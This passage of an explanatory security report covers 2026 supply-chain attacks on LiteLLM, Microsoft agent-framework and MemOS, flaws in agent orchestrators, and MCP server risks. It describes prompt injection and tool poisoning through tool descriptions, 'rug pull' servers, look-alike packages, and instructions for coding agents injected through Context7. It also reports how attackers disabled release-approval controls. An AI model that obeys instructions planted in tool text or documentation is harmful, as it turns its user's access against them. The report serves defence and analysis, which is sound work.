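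The figures therefore count what appeared in that dataset, not confirmed break-ins. The summary of *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) is more careful than its headline, stating that the releases "may have exposed" these organisations' credentials. Press reports named NVIDIA, Siemens and the London Stock Exchange Group among others, but a company's appearance in the dataset doesn't show that anyone used its credentials to break into its systems.

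The figure of 434,000 pipelines is harder to interpret because it is more than three and a half times the number of malicious downloads that PyPI counted. Internal copies of the package could explain part of the gap, since one download can supply many pipelines. The count may also include pipelines that never installed LiteLLM but that a stolen credential could access, or victims from other parts of TeamPCP's campaign. It is therefore not a reliable count of infected LiteLLM installations.

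Australian police have since charged two men alleged to be members of TeamPCP, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

### The new release pipeline

LiteLLM paused all releases after the March attack. Dholakia and Jaff report that the company replaced the affected keys, deleted about 6,000 old branches of its code, and brought in Google's Mandiant to investigate. LiteLLM's engineers and a second security firm, Veria Labs, examined the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering. The engineers also checked that earlier PyPI packages matched the public source.

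On 30 March, LiteLLM released version 1.83.0 through a new pipeline called CI/CD v2. The pipeline ran tests and security scans in environments separate from publishing, so a tampered scanner would no longer run in the same environment as the publishing credentials. LiteLLM also moved its release process into a separate code repository.

LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, which lets a named build workflow publish releases to PyPI using a short-lived credential. This replaced the kind of password the attackers had stolen in March.

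The company also began signing its Docker images with Cosign so that users could check where an image came from. It pinned tools in its build system and planned a waiting period before adopting new versions of its dependencies. LiteLLM announced that it was adding SLSA provenance.

Meanwhile, Veria Labs and independent researchers were finding ordinary vulnerabilities in the gateway. Version 1.83.0 fixed several of these, including a critical flaw that let people bypass the login check if the operator had turned on an optional feature. In April, LiteLLM disclosed that a separate flaw in the code that checks API keys could let an attacker interfere with the gateway's database queries. It affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had recommended in March as the last safe version. Users who had stayed on 1.82.6 to avoid the malware therefore had to update.

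### October: an old key and an owner's token

Wang (2026) wrote the most complete account of the October attack, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, with LiteLLM's director of security, Oliver Jensen. It replaces the company's earlier status updates, some of which were wrong. The Korean forum post, for example, repeats an early theory that the attacker found a developer's token in the logs of a LiteLLM server exposed to the internet.

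On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to one of the company's internal systems, a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform. The company quickly noticed, overwrote the file and decided to revoke the exposed keys, but it never revoked the master key. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used that key to get in.

The Agent Platform was an experimental system for coding agents that proposed changes to LiteLLM's software. The agents needed GitHub access to submit their proposals. LiteLLM gave the platform an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation, although it could have created a separate account with permission to do little else. GitHub usually asks for a second login factor before a sensitive change, but this didn't help because the token came from a session that had already passed that check.

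The attacker took the token from the software around the agents and gained control of every LiteLLM repository, without needing an agent to misbehave or a prompt injection to succeed. The agents' containment should have included restricted credentials, and this failure exposed the gateway that other companies use to contain their own agents.

The attacker then used this access to collect more credentials, including tokens for two engineers with permission to maintain the project. Wang reports that the attacker searched LiteLLM's other internal systems mainly for keys to AI models.

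Over the next 11 days, LiteLLM's controls caused the attacker some difficulty. The attacker tried to change the release repository by the normal route but failed because only a few people could approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off that restriction, which was easier to notice.

The attacker's last obstacle was the approval rule for releases. Normally, an engineer with permission had to start a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker had tokens for two engineers and could therefore complete both steps.

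Restoring the stricter rule would probably not have stopped the attack because, as Wang points out, anyone with the owner's token could have removed the rule. Wang believes the attacker used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention. If the office device had still been required, the attacker would have had to override another control and leave another suspicious entry in the logs, but someone at LiteLLM would still have had to notice that entry.

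### Who was exposed in October?

The pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM found out shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was unavailable from 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. The version was therefore available for about 1 hour and 44 minutes on PyPI and just over two and a half hours as Docker images.

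| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Who published them | The attackers, with stolen credentials | LiteLLM's pipeline, under the attacker's control |
| Time available on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | About 1 h 44 min |
| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Malicious for about 2 h 34 min |
| Reported downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |

The October attack was more dangerous for gateways themselves because it also included Docker images. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the malicious images were available under the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" as well as the version number. A project can move a tag from one image to another, so an operator who had chosen "main-stable" out of caution could have received the malware. Users of LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

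According to Cornelißen, the malware copied the provider keys from the gateway's database, along with cloud credentials and other secrets from the machine. It also installed a way for the attacker to run further code. On a gateway server, that could let the attacker read the prompts and replies passing through or change an agent's limits, although LiteLLM has publicly reported only the theft of credentials, not tampering with traffic.

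Even a machine that never used LiteLLM after installing it was at risk. Martin reports that Microsoft found the malware was designed to run whenever Python started, including for unrelated programs. On a machine shared by an orchestrator and several tools, the damage therefore wasn't limited to the program that depended on LiteLLM. According to the Korean forum post, users had to delete the malicious code before installing a safe version, because installing over it would leave part of it behind.

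The count of 49,000 downloads comes from Wiz, a Google-owned security company. It averages about 470 downloads a minute over the exposure window, compared with about 780 in March. The lower rate might mean that more users had pinned their versions, but PyPI and Wiz may count downloads differently, and LiteLLM's normal traffic could have changed over the seven months.

Martin also reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Security companies call this LLMjacking, in which criminals run models on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill. The testing suggests that the attacker wanted access to models, among other things, which fits the search for model keys inside LiteLLM's own systems. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach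 linked to the release.

### Why the March changes were not enough

On 30 October, LiteLLM published *What we are changing after October 21*, a follow-up explaining why its earlier hardening had not prevented the attack and what it would do next. Wang and Jensen show how the attacker got around the earlier hardening.

Those changes mainly addressed the March failure, in which a tampered tool inside the pipeline stole a password. In October the attacker had the same authority as the person in charge of the pipeline. Separate build environments can stop a scanner from reading a publishing password, but they do little against someone who can change the publishing instructions.

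Trusted publishing had a similar limit. PyPI no longer depended on a stored password, but it depended instead on LiteLLM's release workflow, and the attacker controlled what that workflow published. LiteLLM's official pipeline also signed the malicious release, so in that sense the signature was genuine. Whether provenance checks could have distinguished either malicious release from a normal one depends on what a user checked besides the builder's identity.

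The pipeline also still contained some long-lived credentials. Wang says the attacker searched LiteLLM's automated build systems for secrets and found the two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM had set out in March to reduce the number of sensitive credentials in its builds. By October it had removed the one that mattered most for publishing to PyPI, but those that remained could still help someone pass the approval check.

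In its first notice, in October, LiteLLM emphasised that the attacker had defeated "multiple independent security controls". Its later account suggests the controls were much less independent, since the owner's token could override both the restrictions on the release repository and the rule for approving releases. As with the backup defences in runc, the second control helped less than it seemed to because the same failure could disable both.

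Revoking the master key in May would have closed the route the attacker used. But the larger mistake was probably giving the Agent Platform an owner's token. Companies will sometimes leak a key and fail to revoke it. With a token that only allowed proposing changes, that lapse would have been much less serious, because somebody would still have had to review and accept the attacker's proposals.

The Trivy and LiteLLM teams each discovered a leak and began replacing credentials, but missed one that an attacker later used. Trivy's missed credential gave attackers access to its users within three weeks, while LiteLLM's caused no known harm for more than four months.

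### LiteLLM's response to the second attack

Once LiteLLM suspected that GitHub accounts were compromised, it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it trusted. It locked its public registries to prevent further releases and assumed that the attacker had copied every credential it owned. It then began revoking all of them, including those for outside services, even where it had no evidence that the attacker had reached them.

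LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. In November it moved to keyless signing, in which the build system proves its identity each time and receives a temporary certificate. This leaves no permanent key that a thief could steal and use to sign images elsewhere. Keyless signing alone would not stop someone who controls the official pipeline from signing a malicious image there, as the October attacker did.

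The company has also created a private registry for urgent security fixes. For the most severe vulnerabilities, organisations that use the registry will receive a fix before LiteLLM publishes the change and its security advisory. The company reasons that attackers can use AI agents to turn a public fix into an attack before users have updated. But people who rely on the public releases will stay vulnerable for longer without knowing it.

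LiteLLM announced changes to its release schedule on 2 November, less than two weeks after an attacker exploited a rule that had been relaxed to allow more frequent releases. On 23 November it reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had been helping to harden LiteLLM and that more fixes were coming.

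## How have agent frameworks been compromised?

On 17 November 2026, less than four weeks after the second LiteLLM attack, someone published two malicious releases of agent-framework, the official Python package for Microsoft's open-source orchestrator. In September, attackers had done the same to MemOS, a framework that gives agents a memory. Unlike a gateway such as LiteLLM, these frameworks run inside the agent or beside it, so the attackers could have interfered with its approval checks. No one has reported such interference, only the theft of credentials and other data.

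### Two malicious releases in 33 minutes

Microsoft Agent Framework is a family of Python packages. The agent-framework package is a metapackage, which contains hardly any code and exists mainly to install the others. Most of the framework's own code is in agent-framework-core.

The attacker uploaded version 1.26.1 to PyPI at 20:35 UTC. SafeDep, a company that scans new packages, says it flagged the release 22 minutes later (*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI*, 2026). By 21:08 PyPI had stopped serving 1.26.1, but whoever took it down had not revoked the attacker's permission to publish. The attacker then uploaded much the same malware as version 1.26.2, which SafeDep flagged after four minutes.

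KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) puts the end of the attack at about 21:20. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a post for the security company Wiz, records only that both releases were gone by 21:30. The exposure window was therefore 45 to 55 minutes, about a third of the time that LiteLLM's malicious releases were available in March.

Nobody has published a count of the malicious downloads. The package normally gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or four a minute, so it would get about 200 in an average 50 minutes, far fewer than LiteLLM. The true figure could be higher, because the attack happened during the American working day, or lower, because some users would have asked for an older version.

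Like the October LiteLLM malware, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the framework. It copied secrets from credential files, environment settings where build systems often keep passwords, and other programs running on the machine. It looked for keys to OpenAI's models, cloud accounts, code repositories and package registries.

The attacker collected all this through a free public service for inspecting web requests. The service stores only a small number of requests, which limited the damage. According to Read, it captured at most 50, possibly from fewer than 50 machines, since one machine could send its secrets each time Python started. But a single request could contain dozens of working credentials.

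The malware also requested new credentials. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a program can have a managed identity, which lets it request short-lived tokens instead of storing a password. The malware requested tokens for a dozen Microsoft services, including the one that stores secrets, and the second release added GitHub's build system. Short-lived tokens give little protection against code that already runs inside a build job, because the job must be able to request them. An operator can still limit the damage by giving the job's identity few permissions.

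It is unclear how many of these requests worked. KBY Technologies reports that the security company StepSecurity had not confirmed that the malware obtained any token, and that JFrog found a mistake that would have made one type of request fail. Another company, Endor Labs, thought the attacker had written the malware mainly for automated build systems. If so, most victims probably lost the credentials of a build server rather than those of a running agent. Someone with those credentials might still be able to alter the agents that the server builds.

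Both malicious releases still installed the genuine core package, so agents kept working and their owners had no obvious reason to investigate. In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, by product architect Taylor (2026), Microsoft tells affected users to replace every credential the machine could reach and rebuild the machine from a clean image. Going back to version 1.26.0 on the same machine is not enough. According to KBY Technologies, one reason is that the usual command for removing a Python package starts Python, which runs the malware again.

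### What Microsoft has not explained

Taylor wrote on 25 November that someone had uploaded both versions "without authorization" and that the malicious code was never in the framework's repository. Taylor did not explain how the attacker gained access.

Read found no version in the public source that matched the releases. Microsoft normally publishes agent-framework and its core package together under the same version number, but no new core package accompanied these releases. The attacker probably built the files elsewhere and uploaded them directly, as TeamPCP did with LiteLLM in March. Users had no provenance attestation to check, because Microsoft had not published one even for the genuine 1.26.0.

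SafeDep found that PyPI listed two maintainers for the project, Microsoft's account and one created on the day of the attack. PyPI does not reveal who uploaded a file, so it is suspected but not confirmed that the upload came from the new account. Nobody has explained how the new account got permission to publish. A project's owner normally has to add a new maintainer, which suggests that the attacker controlled or deceived someone with that power.

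In May 2026, attackers had compromised another Microsoft package, durabletask, by using a stolen token to upload three malicious versions (1.4.1 to 1.4.3) to PyPI. Developers use durabletask to build workflows that can continue after a failure. It isn't an agent framework, but like an orchestrator, it keeps track of long tasks.

The durabletask malware was built to do more. The news report *For the 2nd time in weeks, Microsoft packages laced with credential stealer* describes how it stole credentials from the main cloud services, password managers and the settings of more than 90 developer tools, then spread to other machines through the victim's cloud accounts. The package had 400,000 downloads a month, about twice as many as agent-framework. Investigators have linked the attack to TeamPCP. SafeDep found no overlap in the malware or infrastructure used in May and November, and Read has not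 connected the attacks either. A stolen upload token would also not explain the new maintainer account on agent-framework.

Microsoft took the agent-framework repository offline as a precaution and had given no date for reopening it when Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) came out on 1 December. The repositories for ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's widely used software for running AI models, disappeared on the same evening as the attack. KIberblick's *ONNX Runtime ist von GitHub verschwunden* (2026) found eight of them missing the next morning. Installed copies kept working, but some builds and installations failed because they needed to download files from GitHub. Many affected teams may not have known that they used ONNX Runtime, because other AI tools often install it as a transitive dependency.

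Neither Microsoft nor the researchers have linked ONNX Runtime to the malware. The Register, a technology news site, suggested that the attacker had gained access to an administrator's account for Microsoft's GitHub organisation. That could explain both disappearances, but KBY Technologies found nobody who had confirmed it.

### How pinning version 1.26.0 left four packages open

Taylor advises people who avoided the malware to pin agent-framework to exactly 1.26.0 or to pin the exact sub-packages they need, but these options do not give the same protection. The simplified dependency tree below uses the rules and publishing permissions that SafeDep found on 18 November.

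```
                                  Version           Could the suspect
                                  accepted          account publish it?

agent-framework                   exactly 1.26.0    yes
└── agent-framework-core[all]     exactly 1.26.0    no
    ├── agent-framework-openai    any below 2.0     yes
    ├── agent-framework-purview   any below 2.0     yes
    ├── agent-framework-redis     any below 2.0     yes
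    └── agent-framework-tools     any below 2.0     yes
```

The word in square brackets names an optional set of dependencies. Because agent-framework requires the core package with "all", it also requires the packages in that set. The core package is fixed at 1.26.0, but its optional set allows any release of these four packages below 2.0.

Suppose the holder of the suspect account had published a malicious agent-framework-openai 1.18.3 on 18 November, when the current version was 1.18.2. A company that had pinned agent-framework to 1.26.0 could still have received the malicious release when it rebuilt its agent. Its own dependency file would not have changed, as in the invented url-parser example.

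SafeDep found that the latest releases of all four packages dated from 12 November or earlier, before the account existed, and Taylor later confirmed that the attack had not affected them. But on 18 November the account still had permission to publish all four. Taylor's statement does not mention the account, so users cannot tell from it whether Microsoft has removed that permission.

A lock file for the whole tree, made before the attack, would have closed this gap. Taylor's second option also works for the sub-packages if the user pins each one and leaves out the "all" set, and it installs less software. Microsoft could instead pin exact versions inside the optional set, but it would then have to publish a new core package for users to get each fix to one of the four.

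### Malicious code in an agent's memory

MemOS, made by MemTensor, stores information from an agent's earlier work and retrieves it when relevant. The project has about 11,500 stars on GitHub. Four malicious releases of two of its packages appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on 23 September 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026). Three were releases of an npm plugin that connects OpenClaw to MemOS, and the fourth was version 2.0.34 of MemoryOS, the Python package on PyPI.

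The attackers reached both npm and PyPI through MemTensor's own release pipeline. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) relays SafeDep's finding that they altered the pipeline to capture its publishing tokens. 林 reports that the changes came through a maintainer's GitHub account, but nobody has confirmed how the attackers got that access. As with LiteLLM in March, long-lived publishing tokens were accessible to code that should not have been able to read them.

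The malicious code in the OpenClaw plugin ran when the agent started and each time the agent searched its memory. At each search, the code received the user's current prompt. A memory plugin needs the prompt to decide what to retrieve, so the attackers did not have to bypass any restriction to get it. An operator reviewing the plugin's permissions would have had no reason to refuse it access to the prompt.

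The code also searched for credentials, including those for package registries, GitHub, Amazon's cloud and the payment company Stripe. Victims can replace stolen keys, but they cannot undo the leak of a prompt that contains a customer's medical details or an unpublished contract. 林 warns that the attack exposed such data, though neither 林 nor Antipov reports a confirmed case of someone misusing a stolen prompt.

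Many defences against malicious npm packages focus on installation, when a package can run a script automatically. A developer can block these scripts, and a security company can install a new package in a sandbox and watch what it does. Antipov explains that blocking the scripts would not have stopped the MemOS malware, because it didn't use them. A sandboxed installation would have looked normal. To see the malicious behaviour, a tester would also have had to start OpenClaw with the plugin or, for the Python package, load the library in a program.

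A scanner can examine a package's files before the code runs, which is how SafeDep caught the first malicious agent-framework release. Such a scanner can still miss well-disguised code, and the MemOS malware was a compiled program, which is generally harder to examine than a readable script. The attackers also released clean versions of the plugin between the malicious ones, so finding nothing wrong with version 0.1.22 would not have shown that 0.1.23 was safe.

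The malware was a worm, with code to spread itself by using stolen tokens to publish infected versions of a victim's own packages. Antipov reports that the security company Aikido had found no sign of it spreading beyond MemTensor's two packages. Both registries had removed the malicious releases by 28 September. Neither report gives the number of victims or the time of removal, so it is unclear how long the releases were available.

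### Vulnerabilities in orchestrators

Security researchers report far more vulnerabilities in agent frameworks than malicious releases of them. In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa analysed all 1,352 reviewed security advisories for PyPI packages from January to June 2026. AI tools accounted for 347 of these, a share that rose from 16% in January to 34% in June. Of the AI advisories, 71% were rated high or critical, compared with 45% of the rest. Costa's employer, Safety, sells a vulnerability database and so benefits from alarming figures, but the advisories come from a public source.

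As with sandbox flaws, these numbers partly reflect how hard people were looking. One agent framework, PraisonAI, had 120 of the 347 advisories, 38 of which came out on a single day. Costa believes someone was auditing it systematically. The LangChain family of packages had only six, but this does not show that LangChain is twenty times safer. Even without PraisonAI, the monthly number of AI advisories grew from 16 to 47.

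About a third of the AI flaws involved a failure to check who was making a request or whether they had permission. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3537* (2026), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, describes one such flaw in PraisonAI, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. A documented way of launching a team of agents also opened a web service that let anyone who could reach it list the agents and run them without logging in, so a stranger could use whatever access the owner had given the agents.

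A related PraisonAI flaw, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-466* (2026), let strangers read agents' instructions and run or remove the agents. This happened because the software skipped its access check if the operator had not set a token. Setting one prevents this, but a safer design would refuse to start without it. All 120 PraisonAI advisories that Costa counted have a fixed version.

Other flaws let an attacker run code on the machine that hosts the agent. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-256* (2026) describes one in the Agno framework, which has a severity of 9.3 and was fixed in version 2.3.24. The attacker's code starts outside the agent's sandbox, as a malicious package in the orchestrator would.

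A flaw in Pydantic AI could let attackers get around network limits. According to the vulnerability search service Vulners, an attacker could misuse the framework's file download function in applications that accepted conversation histories from untrusted users. In this class of flaw, the server fetches an address that the attacker chose, possibly one on an internal network that the attacker could not reach directly. A firewall may let the request through because it comes from the company's own server. Version 1.56.0 fixed the flaw.

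Two flaws from 2025 affected better-known tools. Langflow, which lets people build agents by connecting boxes on a screen, had a flaw that let strangers run code on its server without logging in. Version 1.3.0 fixed it. In December, LangChain fixed a flaw in its core package that could reveal secrets from the agent's environment.

In some cases, the attacker only had to get text to the model. afadeev, in *What the 2026 agent-framework RCE wave taught us about trust, tooling*, counts five high-severity flaws that researchers disclosed within about two months of 2026 in Semantic Kernel, AutoGen Studio and the LangChain ecosystem. A prompt injection led the model to produce a harmful tool call, which caused the framework to run code on its own machine. Better prompt filtering would have addressed only half of the problem, because the framework also trusted the model's output. Its developers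 could fix that in ordinary code.

### Have malicious releases or honest flaws done more harm?

The attacks on durabletask, MemOS and agent-framework involved nine malicious releases. Costa counted 347 advisories for AI tools in six months, though many of those tools are not orchestrators. Accidental flaws are much more common than malicious releases. However, an advisory means only that an attack is possible, and Costa did not measure how many of the flaws anyone had exploited.

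Attackers are known to have exploited at least one of the flaws, the one in Langflow, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. Documented thefts through malicious releases are easier to find, partly because each release was an attack from the moment it appeared. Anyone who ran one on a machine with valuable credentials was likely to lose them.

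The public record probably exaggerates the difference. Security companies scan new packages constantly and compete to announce a malicious one within minutes. But a company may not notice when someone breaks into its agent server through an unpatched flaw, and if it does, it may have good reasons to keep quiet. Evidence collected this unevenly can't provide a reliable ratio between the two kinds of harm.

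The flaws may well expose more installations than the malicious agent-framework releases did, and for longer. Those releases were available for less than an hour, while the Pydantic AI flaw was present in every release from 0.0.26 until 1.56.0.

Taylor's advice to stay on version 1.26.0 protects users of Microsoft's framework from another malicious release of the main package. But if someone finds a serious flaw in that version, users will have to wait for Microsoft to tell them which newer one is safe.

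## How exposed are MCP servers?

The MCP servers in the invented support agent hold the logins for the file store and the ticket system. A malicious or faulty server can misuse its login, as any bad program could. It can also influence what the agent does with its other tools, because the model reads the text each server supplies. Criminals have already used MCP servers to copy emails and distribute password-stealing malware. Most of the alarming reports, however, describe flaws that researchers have demonstrated but no attacker is publicly known to have used.

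### How a server reaches a user

A local MCP server is usually a package from npm or PyPI. In the host's settings, the user adds the command that starts the server, and this command often also downloads the package. Unless the command specifies an exact version, restarting the server may download a newer release that nobody at the company has examined.

A remote server runs on its operator's machines. The user gives the host the server's web address and usually logs in, which grants the server access to an account. Hosting platforms such as Smithery build servers from developers' source code and run them for users, who must trust both the developer and the platform.

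A marketplace is mainly a catalogue. Each listing links to a package, a code repository or a remote address, and the type of link determines what the user can control.

| | Where the code runs | Who can change it | What the user can pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local package | The user's machine | The publisher, with a new release | The exact package file |
| Remote service | The operator's machines | The operator, at any time | Nothing |
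| Hosting platform | The platform's machines | The developer or the platform | Nothing |

Without a sandbox, a malicious local server can read the user's files as soon as it starts. A remote server can't read the disk, but it can misuse any account the user has connected and keep any data the host sends.

Some hosts let people install a local server with one click. The Model Context Protocol requires these hosts to show the exact command in full and get the user's approval before running it, but only recommends running the server in a sandbox. Without a sandbox, approval has limited value, because the command typically names a package and doesn't show the code inside.

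### Why the model reads a server's text

The host puts each tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs in the prompt, so the model may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a description, as in Chu's example. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) calls this tool poisoning and notes that the user may never see the instructions.

A sandbox doesn't stop this. Suppose the company gives the support agent a third server that looks up exchange rates and has no access to files or tickets. If that server is malicious, the sandbox can keep its code from reading an export log, but its description could still lead the model to fetch one through the file server and include it in a currency query. The file server would receive an ordinary request from the right host and use its own login to answer it.

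A malicious tool can affect an agent without being used, because the model reads every tool description it receives. Acharya and Gupta report that the security company Invariant Labs showed that a tool offering a "fact of the day" could lead an agent to leak a user's entire WhatsApp history. They also describe tool shadowing, in which a malicious server offers a tool with the same name as a legitimate server's tool and receives requests meant for that server.

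The MCPTox benchmark measured how often models follow such instructions, using 1,312 malicious test cases built around 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model. That figure is too old to show how current models behave, but the underlying problem remains because models have to follow some guidance in tool descriptions to use tools at all.

### A server can change after approval

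An MCP server's code can change after a company has reviewed and approved it. The company can prevent this for a local server by pinning the package and its dependencies to hashes. It can't pin a remote server's code, which the operator can change without publishing a new version number.

The descriptions can change too, because the host fetches them from the server, which can return different text later. Acharya and Gupta use the name "rug pull" for a server that offers harmless tools until the user approves it and then changes them. A host can store a fingerprint of each description and require new approval if the text changes, but this doesn't detect a server that changes what a tool does and keeps the same description.

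Existing tests mostly don't cover this problem. Of the three MCP security benchmarks that Acharya and Gupta compare, only one covers changes after approval, and only partly. None covers a server with a compromised dependency. A model's good scores on all three would therefore be little help in judging the risk from a server's next release. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) does list missing integrity and verification controls as a separate category of threat.

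### The package that copied every email

Postmark, a service that companies use to send automated emails, kept the code of its official MCP server on GitHub. An outside developer copied that code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp, according to the security company Koi, which discovered the attack.

The first fifteen versions of the server worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added a single line that sent the developer a blind copy of every email, which could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) reports Koi's claim that this was the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

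Requiring approval for tool calls would not have helped. If the support agent asked to email a customer, the employee would see the correct address and text, and the server would add the hidden recipient afterwards. Limiting network access would probably have failed too, because the copy went out through the mail service that the server was supposed to use. The host's log would contain only the request the host had sent, but the extra recipient would appear in the mail service's log, which Koi advised users to check.

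Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports that postmark-mcp first appeared on 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If so, its fifteen benign versions gave users very little evidence about its developer. Koi describes the package as a trusted part of developers' daily work and uses it to warn that a tool can be benign for months before it turns malicious, but these dates suggest a much shorter history.

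The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, while ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 before the package was removed. These figures are consistent if the package was available for little more than a week. Koi guessed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, and from this estimated that 300 organisations were losing a combined 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But the real number of organisations could be far below 300, because some downloads were of versions without the malicious code and others were probably repeats or security scans, as with LiteLLM.

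The developer deleted the package after Koi asked for an explanation. This stopped new installations, but people who had already installed the server had to remove it themselves and replace any password or key that had passed through their email. The malware entry in the public OSV database, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September, nine days after the malicious release.

Pinning an earlier version would have protected existing users. Installing the server from Postmark's own repository would have avoided the impostor altogether.

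### Look-alike servers

In April 2026 UpGuard (2026), a company that monitors security risks, warned that MCP catalogues were full of servers with names close to those of well-known brands. In February, Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) had already revealed the main attack in UpGuard's report.

SmartLoader is a criminal operation that used to spread malware mainly through pirated software. It copied a genuine MCP server that connects AI assistants to data from the Oura Ring, a health tracker. Straiker reports that the attackers spent months creating fake GitHub accounts and copies of the project to make theirs look active. They then got a version containing malware listed on a marketplace called MCP Market.

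The visible source code matched the original, and the malware was in an extra file in the download. Someone who reviewed only the source would have missed it, as with LiteLLM's malicious releases in March. The malware stole browser passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. The user had already downloaded and run a malicious program, so the attack didn't require deceiving the model or misusing MCP.

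Straiker writes that the campaign exposed thousands of developers but doesn't report how many installed the server. A page from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes*, is not independent evidence of whether the attack caused harm. Its summary and explanation are both AI-generated, and the summary describes an attack that stole credentials while the explanation states that no harm has occurred.

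UpGuard examined 18,000 settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in public GitHub repositories and found mistyped and nearly identical server names. Developers do make the mistakes a look-alike attack depends on, but a mistyped name does harm only if an attacker has registered it. UpGuard also found between 3 and 15 look-alikes per brand on MCP.so, a large catalogue. Some may be legitimate, since anyone can write an unofficial connector for a popular service and would naturally name the service in its title.

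In July, Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) provided better evidence of deliberate deception on a large scale. It traced about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories to one operation, which also distributed SmartLoader. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or skills, with the peak in April, and these appeared more than 600 times in public AI catalogues. Island measured over 14 million downloads for the whole operation, but roughly nine in ten of the repositories posed as something else, so that total can't be used to estimate how many people installed a malicious MCP server.

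### Flaws in a hosting platform, a bridge and a documentation server

When one platform runs servers for many developers, a flaw in the platform can expose many of those servers at once. In June 2025 the security company GitGuardian found that a submitted server's build settings could make the hosting platform Smithery read files from its own build system. One of those files contained a credential that gave access to more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. An attacker could have changed those servers or collected the keys that users sent to them, without touching the developers' code. Smithery fixed the flaw within days, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

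The Smithery flaw resembles the problem with the LiteLLM gateway. Smithery held a credential for everything it ran, although building one server required access only to that server. Reviewing individual servers more carefully would not have protected their users.

Another flaw affected mcp-remote, a small package that lets a host designed for local servers connect to remote ones. JFrog disclosed in July 2025 that a malicious remote server could use it to run commands on the user's machine. This was possible because, during login, mcp-remote took a web address from the server and passed it unsafely to the operating system. MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected, and version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

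The flaw had a severity of 9.6 out of 10. AI Shield Daily (2026) notes that it threatened people following official guides from Cloudflare, Hugging Face and Auth0, so a well-documented set-up was no protection. The flaw also removed the main security benefit of a remote server, which is that its code stays off the user's machine. Model Context Protocol guidance is now that hosts should accept only web addresses for login and never open them through a command shell.

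Context7 is an MCP server that gives coding agents current documentation for software libraries. In 2026 the company Noma Security showed that someone who registered a library there could attach instructions for AI agents, which Context7 delivered with the documentation. A coding agent that looked up the library could treat those instructions as trusted and act on them with its own access to the user's files. Upstash, which runs Context7, has since fixed the flaw.

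The attack did not require tampering with Context7. Its operator was honest and its software worked as its developers intended, but it passed on text from strangers, so pinning the package would have made no difference. Any server that retrieves documents, web pages or tickets carries the same risk, though Context7 made it worse by giving outsiders a place to write instructions specifically for agents.

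### The dispute over command execution

In April 2026 OX Security accused Anthropic of building a serious flaw into MCP itself. The accusation concerns the official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries for building MCP hosts and servers. To start a local server, a host's SDK runs a command from the host's settings, then exchanges messages with the new program through a connection called stdio.

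An outsider who can change those settings can run any command on the host's machine. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the company's researchers did this on six live services. Some of the affected products let people change the settings without logging in. In the coding tool Windsurf, a malicious web page could make the agent add a server to its own settings without the user's approval.

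OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* explains that a logged-in user of LiteLLM, one of the affected products, could run commands on the machine hosting the gateway. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.83.7. Of the ten products in OX's initial summary, three had a fix, one had added a warning, and OX listed the other six only as reported.

OX suggested that Anthropic restrict the SDKs to running only commands declared in advance or only commands on an approved list. OX reports that Anthropic declined, called the behaviour expected, and said that developers were responsible for checking any input that reached the command. LangChain, FastMCP and others also told OX that the behaviour was by design.

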